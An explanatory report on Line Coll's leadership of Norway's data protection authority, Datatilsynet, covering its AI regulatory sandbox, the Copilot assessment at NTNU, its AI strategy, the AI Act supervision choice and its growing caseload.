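# Line Coll, director of Norway's Data Protection Authority, and its work on AI

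## Line Coll's legal career and appointment in 2022

Line Coll is a Norwegian technology lawyer who has led Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, since 1 August 2022. Datatilsynet, which dates from 1980, supervises how companies and public bodies use personal data and advises them on the rules, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has been part of Norwegian law since 2018 through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, which extends much of EU law to Norway. Coll was still director in autumn 2026, when she commented in Digi.no's *Personopplysninger på avveie* on an inspection of three hotel chains.

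The post matters for AI because the GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, whatever technology handles it. A hospital that trains a model on patient records must follow the regulation, as must a shop whose chatbot stores what customers write. Datatilsynet therefore had some authority over most AI systems that deal with people well before the EU adopted a separate AI law in 2024.

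### Law practice and the Privacy Appeals Board

Coll was a partner in the law firm Wikborg Rein when she was appointed, according to *Line Coll new director at Norway's data protection authority* (2022), a notice from MLex, a news service on regulation. Her field was technology and digitalisation, according to a second MLex notice, *Line Coll named new director of Norwegian data protection authority* (2022). Bloomberg Law's profile *The Elite Group of Women Keeping Big Tech in Check* (2024) says she was a partner in a corporate law firm for five years, so she probably became a partner around 2017. Neither that profile nor MLex's summaries of the official announcements mention her degree, university or earlier posts.

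While at the law firm, Coll also served on the Privacy Appeals Board (Personvernnemnda), the independent body that hears appeals against Datatilsynet's decisions, in the term that began on 1 January 2021. The ministry appoints the board's seven permanent members and their substitutes for four-year terms. According to the University of Agder's list of board members, district judge Mari Bø Haugstad chaired the board in that term, with professor Bjørnar Borvik as deputy.

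Coll served about sixteen months of her four-year term. She gave up the seat in April 2022 because of the new appointment, and another lawyer, Malin Tønseth, joined the board on 20 May, according to Personvernnemnda's *Årsmelding 2022* (2023). Coll had moved from the board that reviews Datatilsynet's decisions to leading Datatilsynet itself. She would have known from the inside how the board tests a decision, which is useful for a director, but her former colleagues would now rule on decisions for which she was responsible. The two roles did not overlap, since Coll left the board more than three months before starting at Datatilsynet.

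### The handover and the terms of the post

Coll's predecessor, Bjørn Erik Thon, had been director since 2010. He left in February 2022, after two terms that the authority counts as 12 years, to become Norway's equality and discrimination ombud. Janne Stang Dahl, one of the authority's department heads, acted as director from 4 February. The King in Council (the government meeting formally with the monarch) appointed Coll on 22 April, and she took over on 1 August. Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2022* notes that the authority had three directors within one year, and Coll wrote in the foreword that the changes had naturally affected the staff.

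Thon's second term would have ended in August 2022 anyway, and the government was already preparing for a successor in April 2021. Under the Personal Data Act of 2018, the post would have become permanent unless the ministry set a fixed term by regulation. The ministry then in charge consulted on a six-year term, either renewable once or not renewable. Kommunal- og moderniseringsdepartementet's *Forslag om å forskriftsfeste ansettelsesform for direktør i Datatilsynet* (2021) gave independence as the argument against renewal. A director who hopes for a second term may hold back in dealing with the ministry, or be suspected of it, and either would harm an authority whose job includes criticising government bills. The arguments for renewal were continuity and recruitment. Good candidates might prefer comparable state posts, most of which allow a second term. Allowing a second term is still the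 usual arrangement for top managers in the Norwegian state, according to *Utredning om åremål i statlig tariffområde* (2025).

Datatilsynet clearly preferred the renewable term. In its reply, it gave decisive weight to long-term planning and argued that six years without renewal was short for an organisation with limited resources and a large, complicated field to supervise.

Coll's six-year term runs from August 2022 to the summer of 2028. It is less clear whether she can serve a second term, because the ministry's standing instructions for the authority, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Hovudinstruks for Datatilsynet* (2024), give the length of the term but do not cover renewal. The government cannot dismiss her during her term because the director is an *embetsmann*, a senior official with constitutional protection, who can lose the post early only through a court judgment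 or by reaching the age limit.

### What the authority can do

Most of the authority's work starts with complaints about how an organisation has treated someone's data, or with the breach notifications that organisations must send when the security of personal data has failed. The authority can also open inspections on its own initiative. In 2022 it registered 3,519 cases, received 2,250 breach notifications, started 28 inspections of its own and imposed 17 sanctions, according to its annual report.

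Datatilsynet's sanctions range from a reprimand to a fine. Before the GDPR, the highest possible fine was ten times the base amount in Norway's national insurance scheme, or roughly a million kroner, which was negligible for a large technology company. The maximum is now 20 million euros or, for a company, 4 per cent of global turnover. Datatilsynet can also order an organisation to change or stop its use of personal data, which may well be a heavier sanction than a fine for an AI product. In special cases, it can permit the use of sensitive categories of data under the act that Stortinget, Norway's parliament, adopted in 2018.

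The rest of the authority's work consists of running a guidance service, commenting on bills (46 consultation replies in 2022) and taking part in public debate. The ministry's instructions on public debate have changed during Coll's time. Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet's *Hovedinstruks for Datatilsynet* (2022), in force from January 2023, gave the authority three roles: expert body, supervisor and ombud. As ombud it was to promote privacy as a central value in society and join public debate about it. The instructions that replaced these in 2025 omit the section on the ombud role and require the authority to promote understanding of privacy as a value "in interplay with other societal values". The authority must still communicate actively, and the new text doesn't forbid a director to speak out, but it gives less explicit backing to one who wants to campaign.

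Section 20 of the Personal Data Act rules out instructions to Datatilsynet on individual cases or on its professional work in general, and under the GDPR the director may neither seek nor accept instructions from anyone. The ministry's control is administrative, and includes overall responsibility for the budget and a yearly letter setting out the authority's funds and goals. The ministry also meets the director once a year to discuss pay, assess the director's results and set new targets. The authority sends its annual report to the ministry, which passes it on to parliament with its own comments, as in Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet's *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2022* (2023). These arrangements are ordinary practice for a Norwegian state agency, but they mean the ministry sets the pay of a director who is expected to criticise its bills.

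Datatilsynet's decisions can be overturned on appeal. Complaints go first to Datatilsynet, which either reverses its decision or sends the case to the Privacy Appeals Board (Personvernnemnda). In 2022 Datatilsynet made 301 decisions, received 38 complaints about its decisions, reversed five and sent 22 cases to the board. One appeal that the board settled early in Coll's time as director came from the municipality of Østre Toten. A ransomware attack in 2021 had knocked out nearly all the municipality's services, and it had lost control of large amounts of data about its inhabitants. Datatilsynet fined the municipality 4 million kroner for poor security. The board discussed the case at three meetings and upheld the fine in full in January 2023.

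The decisions that matter most for the big technology companies are often made at the European level. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, as a committee of Stortinget summarised it when Norway adopted the regulation, an organisation should as a starting point deal with only one supervisory authority in the EU and EEA. Meta, Apple and Google have their EU bases in Ireland, so the Irish authority monitors them. Other authorities give their views through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's data protection authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR. Datatilsynet's head of international affairs represents Norway there, according to the conference biography *Tobias Judin*.

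In 2023 Datatilsynet banned Meta from certain uses of personal data in Norway, and several months later EU regulators extended the restrictions across the region. Bloomberg Law called the ban a risky move for such a small office and wrote that it had improved Coll's reputation as the new director.

### The AI work Coll inherited, and her first priorities

Datatilsynet had been working on AI for years before Coll arrived. In 2018 it published a report on AI and privacy, work led by Kari Laumann, a social scientist on the staff, according to the biography *Kari Laumann*. In 2020 Laumann also took the lead in building the authority's regulatory sandbox for AI, in which Datatilsynet helps selected organisations with the legal questions of a new project and publishes what it learns. The sandbox was part of the government's national strategy for AI, according to a second biography, *Ms. Kari Laumann*.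 The report, the sandbox and the authority's own strategy all date from Thon's tenure. The authority's strategy set six goals for the period up to the end of 2023, including a fairer balance of power between individuals and the companies and public bodies that hold their data.

Coll's first priorities lay mostly elsewhere. In November 2022, three months after she started the job, the government-appointed Privacy Commission (Personvernkommisjonen) delivered a large report on the state of privacy in Norway, published as *NOU 2022: 11* in the state's series of official inquiries (Norges offentlige utredninger). The commission found that digitalisation consistently tended to come at the expense of privacy, and it wanted a stronger Datatilsynet. It also saw a problem with how privacy was discussed, describing a debate stuck in legal clauses and compliance, and schoolchildren who were tired of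 hearing about privacy in terms of scolding and bans.

Coll responded in a talk at a privacy conference on 2 December. In her slides, *Synspunkter på forslagene fra Personvernkommisjonen* (Coll, 2022), she shared the commission's worry about digitalisation and agreed that Norway needed a national privacy policy. She argued that privacy had to get out of expert circles and presented it as a defence of basic values in society. She was "curious" how this would work in practice, and used the word again on two later slides, once about a proposed advisory body on the state's use of personal data and once about the plans for schools. She seems to be politely expressing doubt, or at least asking for detail.

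Coll was more definite on other topics, and backed every proposal on schools and kindergartens, where Datatilsynet had called for a separate state body to look after digital systems. She supported a ban on behavioural advertising that uses sensitive data or targets minors, and agreed that the state should look into a general ban. She wanted her own authority to supervise cookies. She mostly agreed with the commission on policing and justice, but had hoped for a braver assessment of the total pressure of surveillance in society. This was the only part of the report she openly found too timid. She also agreed that public bodies needed to think harder about privacy before buying services from the large technology companies.

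Artificial intelligence does not appear on the slides. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two days earlier, and hardly anyone in Norwegian public life was talking about it yet. But several of the positions later mattered for AI, most directly the one on public bodies and big suppliers.

Coll's foreword to the 2022 annual report, signed on 15 March 2023, has a similar emphasis. It opens with the war in Ukraine, which had led the authority to advise Norwegian companies to re-examine their data contracts with Russian and Ukrainian firms. It then discusses cyberattacks, the monitoring of employees working from home and children's privacy, which Coll described as under pressure in schools and kindergartens. She wholeheartedly supported most of the commission's proposals and defended fines in the most serious cases because of the signal they send. She also wrote that the workload had grown in nearly every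 area and that breach notifications had increased, but the report's own table shows a slight fall, from 2,255 in 2021 to 2,250 in 2022. Requests for access to the authority's documents rose by 21 per cent.

In the foreword, Coll discussed AI only in connection with the sandbox. She called the sandbox a success, welcomed the government's decision to make its funding permanent, and announced an outside evaluation for 2023. It took up about five of the authority's roughly sixty full-time positions, which she described as a considerable share but defended as the right use of them.

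## Guidance on AI through the sandbox and the 2024 strategy

The sandbox that Coll defended in her foreword is free and open to companies and public bodies. The format comes from financial supervision, where authorities let firms try new products on a limited number of customers under close watch. Datatilsynet took much of its method from the British data protection authority, according to Agenda Kaupang's *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), the outside evaluation that Coll had announced.

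### From application to final report

In the first rounds, a project had to involve AI, benefit individuals or society, stand to gain from the sandbox, and fall under the Norwegian authority's supervision. Applicants began with a short application and went on to a more thorough round, in which they could refine the project in talks with the authority. An internal committee interviewed all of them. An outside reference group, with members from bodies such as Innovation Norway and the equality and discrimination ombud, helped judge the benefit to society. The authority's management made the final choice, looking for projects that raised questions where the law was unclear and the answer would be useful to others.

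Each participant then agreed a plan with the authority, normally for three to five workshops over three to six months. Datatilsynet's lawyers, technologists and social scientists helped identify privacy problems, suggested legal and technical solutions, and assisted with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written analysis of risks to people that the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of data. In one early project, the welfare agency NAV wanted to predict which people on sick leave would still need follow-up two months later. The team examined whether NAV could lawfully use machine learning for this, and how it could profile people fairly and openly.

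Participants in the sandbox remain responsible for following the law. Datatilsynet cannot grant them exemptions, and it does not approve products or provide a technical platform for testing. However, it does not intend to take corrective measures against participants while they are in the sandbox.

Datatilsynet publishes the project plans and a final report on each project. Officials in the ministries that paid for the scheme told Agenda Kaupang that open publication was meant to stop participants from gaining a competitive advantage. The authority also runs a podcast and a newsletter about the projects. In January 2023 it used three of the projects in a report on how to tell people that an organisation is using AI.

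### The evaluation and the criticism

Six ministries funded the trial period. When the funding became permanent in 2023, the government also widened the sandbox from responsible AI to privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation in general. The ministry reasoned that many organisations avoided even lawful uses of personal data for fear of strict sanctions.

The sandbox's first four rounds drew 25, 21, 11 and 6 applications, and the authority accepted two to four projects each time. It attributed the fall in applications to less marketing and narrower calls for projects. Agenda Kaupang also thought marketing was a cause. It did not see fewer applications as a problem in itself, but warned that so few projects would make it harder to cover a broad range of organisations.

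The evaluation was favourable overall. It drew on 25 interviews, six of them with participants. The participants were very satisfied and especially valued having a critical partner to test their ideas against. Several said they could have bought some of the legal analysis from a law firm, but that the authority's view carried more weight. Datatilsynet had selected these organisations and helped them for free, so their praise is weak evidence of the value to anyone else.

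Most of the sandbox's weaknesses were in areas other than law. Some participants knew more about the technology than the authority did, and those without technical expertise couldn't get adequate technical advice from the sandbox. Datatilsynet's staff conceded that the sandbox should have paid more attention to technology, which can sometimes solve a problem that legal analysis cannot. The authority was slow to approve final reports. Some were too superficial for developers to use, and they seldom referred to earlier decisions or EDPB guidance.

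The sandbox also had limited reach. The newsletter had 591 recipients in March 2023, and the podcast mostly had between 600 and 800 listeners. Outside experts thought the sandbox mainly reached "the congregation", meaning people who already followed the authority, and largely missed universities and big technology companies. The authority's staff agreed that spreading the lessons was essential, because otherwise they would in practice only be offering free consultancy. But they had done little to measure who was using the material.

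Agenda Kaupang did not assess whether the sandbox was worth its cost. The ministries granted 21.2 million kroner for 2020 to 2022, or about 2 million for each of the ten projects completed by April 2023, although the money also covered setup and outreach. That is a lot for advice to ten organisations, but it could be good value if many others rely on the reports. Coll's defence of the spending is hard to test without figures on how widely the reports are used.

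Datatilsynet's role in the sandbox is also awkward because it advises organisations that it may later inspect. Case officers who normally carried out inspections found it hard to switch to advising, and some lawyers were reluctant to give advice they weren't completely sure of. One participant knew of larger companies that were wary of talking to the authority at all. Datatilsynet addresses this in the sandbox's terms, under which it gives guidance without approval and the participant keeps the legal responsibility. This leaves it free to act later, though it would be uncomfortable to penalise a participant for a product that its own staff had helped to shape. DFØ, the state's agency for public and financial management, discussed the double role in its 2024 evaluation of the whole authority, *Både vaktbikkje og førerhund?* ("Both watchdog and guide dog?").

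### The 2025 reorganisation and the projects with the financial supervisor

Datatilsynet changed the sandbox considerably in 2025. According to its *Årsrapport for 2025*, it developed a way to admit projects continuously, changed the scope of its reports to publish findings faster, and began to use more answers from the sandbox in its general guidance. One full-time coordinator now runs the scheme and borrows lawyers, technologists and other staff from the rest of the organisation. The authority says the change is in line with the evaluation. This is true of the faster reporting, but the evaluators had also suggested permanent, experienced project leaders, and a single coordinator only partly meets that suggestion.

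The authority finished two sandbox projects in 2025 and had eight under way at the end of the year. It had completed six in 2022, Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet told parliament. The sandbox was no longer limited to AI, and one of the two projects finished in 2025 concerned a hospital's use of a national system for digital powers of attorney.

Most of the projects under way were run jointly with Finanstilsynet, the financial supervisor. In autumn 2024 the two authorities invited the finance industry to explore how far it could share data to fight economic crime. The company Finterai had brought a version of this problem to the sandbox in 2021. Each bank sees too few criminal transactions to learn what distinguishes them, so its monitoring system flags far too many innocent ones. The banks can't simply pool their records because these contain personal data.

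Datatilsynet gives the number of joint projects as four in Coll's foreword and the overview of the year, but as five in the chapters on the sandbox and data sharing. The projects ended with the launch of a report in February 2026. Coll wrote that the projects had produced concrete results for legislation and for the industry's development of new solutions.

### NTNU and the AI office assistant

The sandbox's most detailed work on generative AI concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. NTNU, a university in Trondheim with 9,000 employees and 43,000 students, tested it in spring 2024. Copilot combines a language model with a search through the e-mails, documents, calendars and chats that the user can open, so it can draw on personal data even when the task isn't about a particular person.

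*Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), Datatilsynet's final report from November, covers what privacy law requires before NTNU and other public bodies can use a tool like Copilot. It leaves out several large questions, including data transfers outside Europe and Microsoft's legal role.

NTNU had assessed "M365 Copilot in operation" as a whole and relied on legitimate interest, one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data. Datatilsynet replied that this did not fit the regulation, because Copilot can serve many purposes and each purpose needs its own legal basis. For the same reason, NTNU's DPIA did not meet the legal requirements.

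Datatilsynet's method was to describe how the organisation performs a task today, describe the same task with Copilot, and assess the difference. It applied this to three examples:

- An employee gathers material for a policy study. The task may involve no personal data at all, but Copilot could bring in data from nearby e-mails and chats, which can make this an entirely new use of personal data.
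- An employee needs minutes of a meeting. The university already records names and decisions, but Copilot adds a recording and a transcript, and with them people's voices and manner of speaking.
- A case officer checks whether an application to a master's programme is complete. The officer already uses the applicant's data, so the university must find out whether Copilot would also draw on other people's, for instance from replies to earlier applicants.

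The organisation then asks whether the new use is necessary, as nearly all the GDPR's legal grounds require. The use is necessary only if the organisation can't reasonably achieve its purpose just as effectively by less intrusive means. NTNU would have to consider how much better Copilot does the job, how much more it intrudes on people, and whether safeguards could reduce the intrusion. Datatilsynet accepted that efficiency can sometimes be part of a public body's purpose, so saving time may count in Copilot's favour.

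The authority also found a problem under Norwegian employment rules, because Copilot logs every interaction and NTNU's administrators could see the log. Datatilsynet thought that the ban on monitoring employees' use of electronic equipment probably covered the log, but that an exception for running the computer network might apply.

The authority concluded that Norwegian organisations can use Copilot, "but not everyone and not for everything". It advised them to put their access controls in order first, because Copilot makes existing weaknesses worse, and then to introduce the tool in small steps, for selected roles and suitable tasks. The authority saw especially high risk in personnel management and advised organisations to consider carefully, or avoid, tasks involving sensitive data. It also told them to look at narrower tools that might meet the same need.

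NTNU had already published its own account, *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024), which it presented as a snapshot of a product in constant development. The university decided against a general rollout, partly because its own information management was not good enough. NTNU's guidance page, *Copilot*, explains that in March 2026 the university restricted employees to using the related Copilot Chat through Teams. It did so because Microsoft was expanding what Copilot Chat could do in Outlook and the university needed time for new privacy and security assessments. An institution that follows Datatilsynet's advice may have to repeat part of the work whenever the supplier changes the product.

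Data protection impact assessments of new digital tools are a lot of work for each university to do alone. In written advice to a committee on AI in higher education, Datatilsynet linked to the NTNU report and suggested that institutions could coordinate these assessments.

### AI in child welfare

In October 2026 Datatilsynet reached a favourable conclusion in a much more sensitive field, child welfare. Its report found that the municipalities of Kongsvinger, Stange and Ringsaker can lawfully use AI in their child welfare services, according to *Historisk KI-gjennomgang* (Blom, 2026), an article in the local government newspaper Kommunal Rapport. These services handle some of the most private information that a municipality holds. Erlend Methi, the authority's legal director, hoped the report would help other municipalities considering AI.

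This was probably a sandbox project, since those are joint projects that end in a report for others to use, although the word "sandbox" does not appear in the newspaper's summary. The summary also does not give the legal reasoning or any conditions. If the sandbox's usual terms applied, the municipalities received guidance, not an approval as the headline's "green light" suggests, and they remain responsible for how they use the tool. Other municipalities would still have to assess their own data and purposes.

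The finding need not conflict with the advice on Copilot. In 2024 Datatilsynet was mainly worried about a general assistant with access to everything its user could open, and it recommended more limited tools as an alternative.

### The AI strategy of March 2024

While the NTNU project was under way, the authority adopted a plan for all its work on AI. Datatilsynet's *Strategi for arbeidet med kunstig intelligens* (2024) sets the overall aim of contributing to responsible development and use of AI. Its four external goals are to make active use of the authority's powers and guidance, learn from the sandbox and share the lessons, work with outside partners, and engage with new AI legislation. Its five internal goals are to build expertise, coordinate work across departments, use AI tools, develop methods for inspecting AI, and write internal guidelines.

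The most specific commitment is on enforcement. Datatilsynet was to inspect AI systems in response to incidents or risk, and give priority to inspections and cases with a large effect on individuals or society. These would set precedents and provide a basis for guidance. This makes sense for a small authority, since one well-chosen decision can influence many organisations that it doesn't have time to inspect.

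The authority has issued much of the guidance. It published the NTNU report in November 2024. In December it published a report on LawAi, a legal AI tool from Juridisk ABC, that covered the possible legal bases for the tool, according to DataGuidance's *Norway* (2024). In 2025 its staff gave talks on AI at work and wrote advice for social media users who did not want platforms to train AI on their posts. The authority also signed an agreement to cooperate with Nkom and Digdir, the communications and digitalisation agencies, in preparing for the AI Act, which requires a separate sandbox.

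Datatilsynet's inspections have lagged behind its guidance on AI. Its annual report for 2024 said that nearly every incoming case involved technological challenges and AI in some way, yet it opened only 18 inspections of its own that year, down from 119 in 2023. The number rose to 55 in 2025, but 50 of these were part of a single review of digital learning platforms in municipal schools. The other five concerned a tool for collecting children's views on their neighbourhoods, two European border and visa databases, camera surveillance in treatment rooms, and a system that extracts research data from patient records. As Datatilsynet describes them, none was aimed at an AI system.

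The authority already had criteria for inspecting AI when it wrote the strategy, so a lack of method does not explain this. The authority's explanation is that minor complaints, which it must handle, take time from inspections and guidance. It judged that its work on AI and data sharing had gone well so far, but it would have liked to inspect more private companies and more organisations that handle large amounts of personal data. Only one of its 55 inspections in 2025 was in the private sector.

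## The AI Act, resources and AI-written complaints, 2024 to 2026

Datatilsynet was one of four candidates to coordinate AI supervision in Norway under the EU's AI Act. The government chose Nkom, the communications authority, but Norway still had no AI law in December 2026. In the meantime, Datatilsynet has dealt with AI under the GDPR. Its caseload has grown much faster than its budget, partly because people use AI to write their complaints.

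### The choice of Nkom

The AI Act entered into force in the EU on 1 August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. It bans AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk and sets requirements for high-risk ones. Most other systems are exempt from such requirements, but there are transparency rules for content such as deepfakes and separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would count as high-risk.

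The ministry asked DFØ to recommend who should enforce the act in Norway. DFØ's *Forvaltningsstruktur for KI-forordningen* (2024), published in August, started from a two-level model. Existing supervisors would check AI in their own sectors, and one of them would also coordinate the others and act as Norway's contact point with the EU. DFØ considered a new body, Datatilsynet, Digdir and Nkom for the coordinating role. It advised against a new body, which would cost too much and take too long to set up when nobody knew how much work the act would bring. It recommended Nkom, and wanted the government to reconsider the arrangement once the act had started to work in practice.

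Digdir helped DFØ interpret the act while being a candidate itself, which put it in a slightly awkward position. However, DFØ took sole responsibility for the recommendations and did not pick Digdir.

Datatilsynet had some obvious strengths as a candidate, since it had worked on AI for years and had run an AI sandbox. But DFØ described the AI Act as mainly a product-safety law, which gives individuals few rights, whereas the GDPR is based on individual rights. That probably counted against Datatilsynet, whose experience is mostly with the GDPR. In the same month, DFØ reported in its evaluation of Datatilsynet that the authority already had too little time for its most important work.

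The government announced in March 2025 that Nkom would be the coordinating supervisor and the contact point. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, the ministry, confirmed this to Datatilsynet in a supplement to its yearly funding letter, *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025*. Datatilsynet kept its supervision under the GDPR and received a share of the work on guidance and on a new sandbox. Coll's foreword to the authority's 2025 annual report, signed on 10 March 2026, discusses AI at some length but doesn't mention Nkom or the AI Act.

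### Two laws for one recruitment tool

The two laws cover different aspects of an AI tool that ranks job applicants. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists analysing CVs as a high-risk use. Once the AI Act applies in Norway, a supervisor under that act would examine the tool as a product, checking whether the supplier has met the requirements for high-risk systems, such as technical documentation and a design that lets a person oversee the results.

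It is less clear which Norwegian authority would do this. DFØ took no position on who should supervise the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include recruitment. The labour inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, seems a natural choice, with Nkom as coordinator.

Datatilsynet would examine what the employer does with the applicants' data. The employer needs a legal basis for using the tool and must show that the use is necessary and tell applicants about it. It would probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. An applicant can complain to Datatilsynet about any of this without waiting for the AI law.

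A carefully tested tool may still be unlawful to use if the employer feeds it information the employer had no right to collect, and an employer with a sound legal basis may have bought a tool that its supplier never tested properly. Some faults would concern both supervisors. For example, a tool that ranked women lower because of skewed training data could breach both the AI Act's data requirements and the GDPR's fairness requirement. The authorities would then have to agree on who acts first, and employers would need advice that covers both laws.

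### The joint sandbox and the consultation

DFØ had recommended that Datatilsynet, Nkom and Digdir cooperate on such advice and run the AI Act's sandbox together. The ministry agreed and gave the three agencies both tasks. The sandbox is to be part of KI-Norge ("AI Norway"), a national arena for innovative and responsible use of AI that the Norwegian Government introduced in *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*. Digdir has since established KI-Norge, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Norway*.

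Datatilsynet reported that during 2025 the agencies formed a working group and drew up a plan for establishing and organising the sandbox. They also worked on dividing the guidance between them and started to plan how they would give it. In August 2026 the government was still setting up the sandbox. Organisations will be able to develop, test and validate AI systems there, according to *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (Estep, 2026), a report from the news agency NTB. Datatilsynet's own sandbox offers legal guidance but no technical platform, so the two could complement each other. However, a company with an AI product that uses personal data may find it hard to know which to approach.

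The ministry sent a draft AI law out for consultation in summer 2025 and received just under 150 responses. Datatilsynet submitted its response on 29 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Norwegian Data Protection Authority submitted consultation statement on proposed Act*. It was one of 45 consultation responses the authority wrote that year, on all kinds of proposals. In most of them, it objected that the ministries had not assessed the effects on privacy well enough.

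Several other responses concerned the division of roles. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Norwegian Consumer Council, wanted the ministry to quickly name the supervisors and the bodies that protect fundamental rights. It also insisted that the market supervisor and the appeals body be independent.

The trade unions disagreed about Nkom. Parat questioned giving it the role alone and proposed a dedicated "algorithm inspectorate", while Styrke supported Nkom on condition that the sector supervisors had a clear part. Juristforbundet, the lawyers' union, thought any coordinator would have to work closely with Datatilsynet, the labour inspectorate and the financial supervisor to use their specialist knowledge. An algorithm inspectorate could develop deeper expertise in AI, but DFØ had advised against creating that kind of new body because of the cost and time.

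### The delayed law

The government originally planned to present a bill in spring 2026 and have the law in force from late summer. In August 2026 Karianne Tung, then minister of digitalisation, told NTB that she aimed to present the bill in spring 2027. The timing also depended on negotiations with the EU about adapting the AI Act to the EEA agreement. The act was not yet part of that agreement in June 2026, according to the legal database Europalov.

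The EU had meanwhile amended the act through a regulation often called the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It gives organisations more time to comply and eases the requirements for some businesses, but adds new prohibited practices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* explains. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that these systems include AI used in employment.

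Norway began a consultation on the EU's changes on 30 October 2026, under a new minister, Torgeir Micaelsen. *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that the ministry explained in its paper that technical standards, guidance and national supervision had all taken longer than expected. The commentator Haraldsen (2026) argued in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi* that Micaelsen's first task had to be an entirely new national AI strategy.

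The EU's postponement makes the Norwegian delay less serious for high-risk systems. The supplier of a recruitment tool does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements in Germany either, and Norway could still have its law in place before December 2027. But since 2 August 2026, organisations in the EU have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes. These duties do not apply in Norway, although Norwegian companies must follow them for systems meant for use in the EU.

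Tung stressed that AI was still regulated despite the delay, citing privacy law, the penal code and copyright law. Until the AI law is in place, Norway will keep relying on Datatilsynet for cases where AI affects individuals.

### DFØ's evaluation of the authority

The ministry had commissioned the evaluation *Både vaktbikkje og førerhund?* because the Privacy Commission wanted a stronger Datatilsynet but hadn't specified what the authority needed. DFØ interviewed organisations and people from different sectors, and a reference group helped it collect and interpret the material.

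DFØ found that the authority achieved a lot with limited resources, and called some of its results impressive. But it also found that many small cases took too much time. Complaints, breach notifications and requests for access to documents had risen sharply since the GDPR took effect, and staff worked largely on whatever came in. This left too little time for inspections, specific guidance and cooperation with other agencies. A complaint took about a year to handle, which DFØ considered unacceptable.

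DFØ attributed this to management as well as volume. The authority had grown from 43 full-time equivalents in 2015 to 64 in 2022, and its management had not kept up. It lacked a good system for managing its work, and its managers had little tradition of setting clear priorities or telling staff how long a case should take. The authority had already begun introducing a new management system and other improvements when DFØ reported.

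Organisations also told DFØ that Datatilsynet did too little to explore what the law allows. Some sector representatives thought it should do more to help find solutions where privacy rules prevent agencies from sharing data about serious social problems. Datatilsynet answered that it often weighs privacy against other interests, but that it can only take part if it has the capacity and is invited early enough. It also said that its job is to protect privacy, and that politicians should decide when privacy conflicts with other important aims. This seems a fair answer for an independent supervisor, but it does little to help an agency that needs a solution under the current law.

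DFØ recommended more resources for Datatilsynet and clear demands for efficiency. It could not estimate how much more money the authority needed, and left Datatilsynet to make a specific case in the budget process. It also wanted more practical guidance and more dialogue during inspections. It saw no need to separate the staff who advise from those who inspect, as long as they were clear about their role. The ministry later removed the ombud role from its instructions, as DFØ had also recommended.

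Datatilsynet replied in its 2025 annual report that it had carried out several efficiency measures and was working on more. But it considered efficiency alone not enough to do its job in a fully responsible way, given the growing number of cases, their complexity and its new tasks.

### More cases for a smaller staff

The authority's figures give a good deal of support to this reply. The last row of the table divides new cases by full-time equivalents.

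| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 3,519 | 4,204 | 4,736 | 5,532 |
| Complaints from individuals | 597 | 591 | 902 | 1,848 |
| Decisions of all kinds | 301 | 303 | 384 | 667 |
| Corrective measures and sanctions | 54 | 42 | 44 | 36 |
| Full-time equivalents | 60.68 | 56.79 | 56.54 | 57.22 |
| Funding, million kroner | 71.0 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| New cases per full-time equivalent | 58 | 74 | 84 | 97 |

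Funding rose by about 23 per cent before adjusting for inflation, but wage costs per full-time equivalent rose by 28 per cent, from 833,900 to 1,066,700 kroner, so the extra money did not pay for extra staff. The size of the fall in staffing depends partly on the counting method. The table uses DFØ's model, while Statistics Norway's method shows a decrease of only one post, from 64 to 63.

Datatilsynet attributed the low figure for 2025 to staff turnover and long vacancies. It used only 92.75 per cent of its funding that year, down from 96.37 per cent in 2022, leaving about 6 million kroner unspent, roughly the wages of six people. A larger budget would not have solved the whole problem in 2025, because the authority did not fill all the posts it could already afford.

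The number of decisions more than doubled over the period, but the count overstates how many cases the authority settled. The 667 decisions in 2025 included 293 orders to hand over information during a case and 168 dismissals, for reasons such as the complaint falling outside the authority's powers. In another 132, the authority found a breach but imposed no measure.

Corrective measures fell by a third between 2022 and 2025. The authority said it had tried to avoid these cases where possible because they require more extensive procedures. It sent 463 letters reminding organisations of their duties, about twice as many as the year before. These letters often solve simple cases, such as a company that has not answered a request for access to personal data, but they deter less than a fine or a public order.

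The quicker methods reduced the average handling time in 2025, even though complaints from individuals had doubled. But the Privacy Appeals Board's workload grew. Datatilsynet sent it 91 cases in 2025, up from 48 in 2024, while the board decided only 22 and upheld the authority in 15 of them. Many organisations and complainants will wait a long time for a final answer.

The ministry has also given the authority extra assignments, including the AI sandbox and work on age limits for social media. For one of them, the ministry asked the authority to use its powers to obtain information from six social media platforms about their storage of biometric data, such as facial features. The authority declined in March 2025, saying it could not legally collect information on the ministry's behalf, but it provided what it already knew.

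### Complaints written with AI

Datatilsynet received 4 complaints written wholly or partly with AI in May 2024 and 54 in May 2025. By December 2025 such complaints made up nearly half of the total, according to Mehammer's Digi.no article *KI-genererte klager presser Datatilsynet* (2026). Staff cannot always tell whether AI has written a text, so these figures are best read as estimates, but mistakes in identifying AI text would not explain such a large increase.

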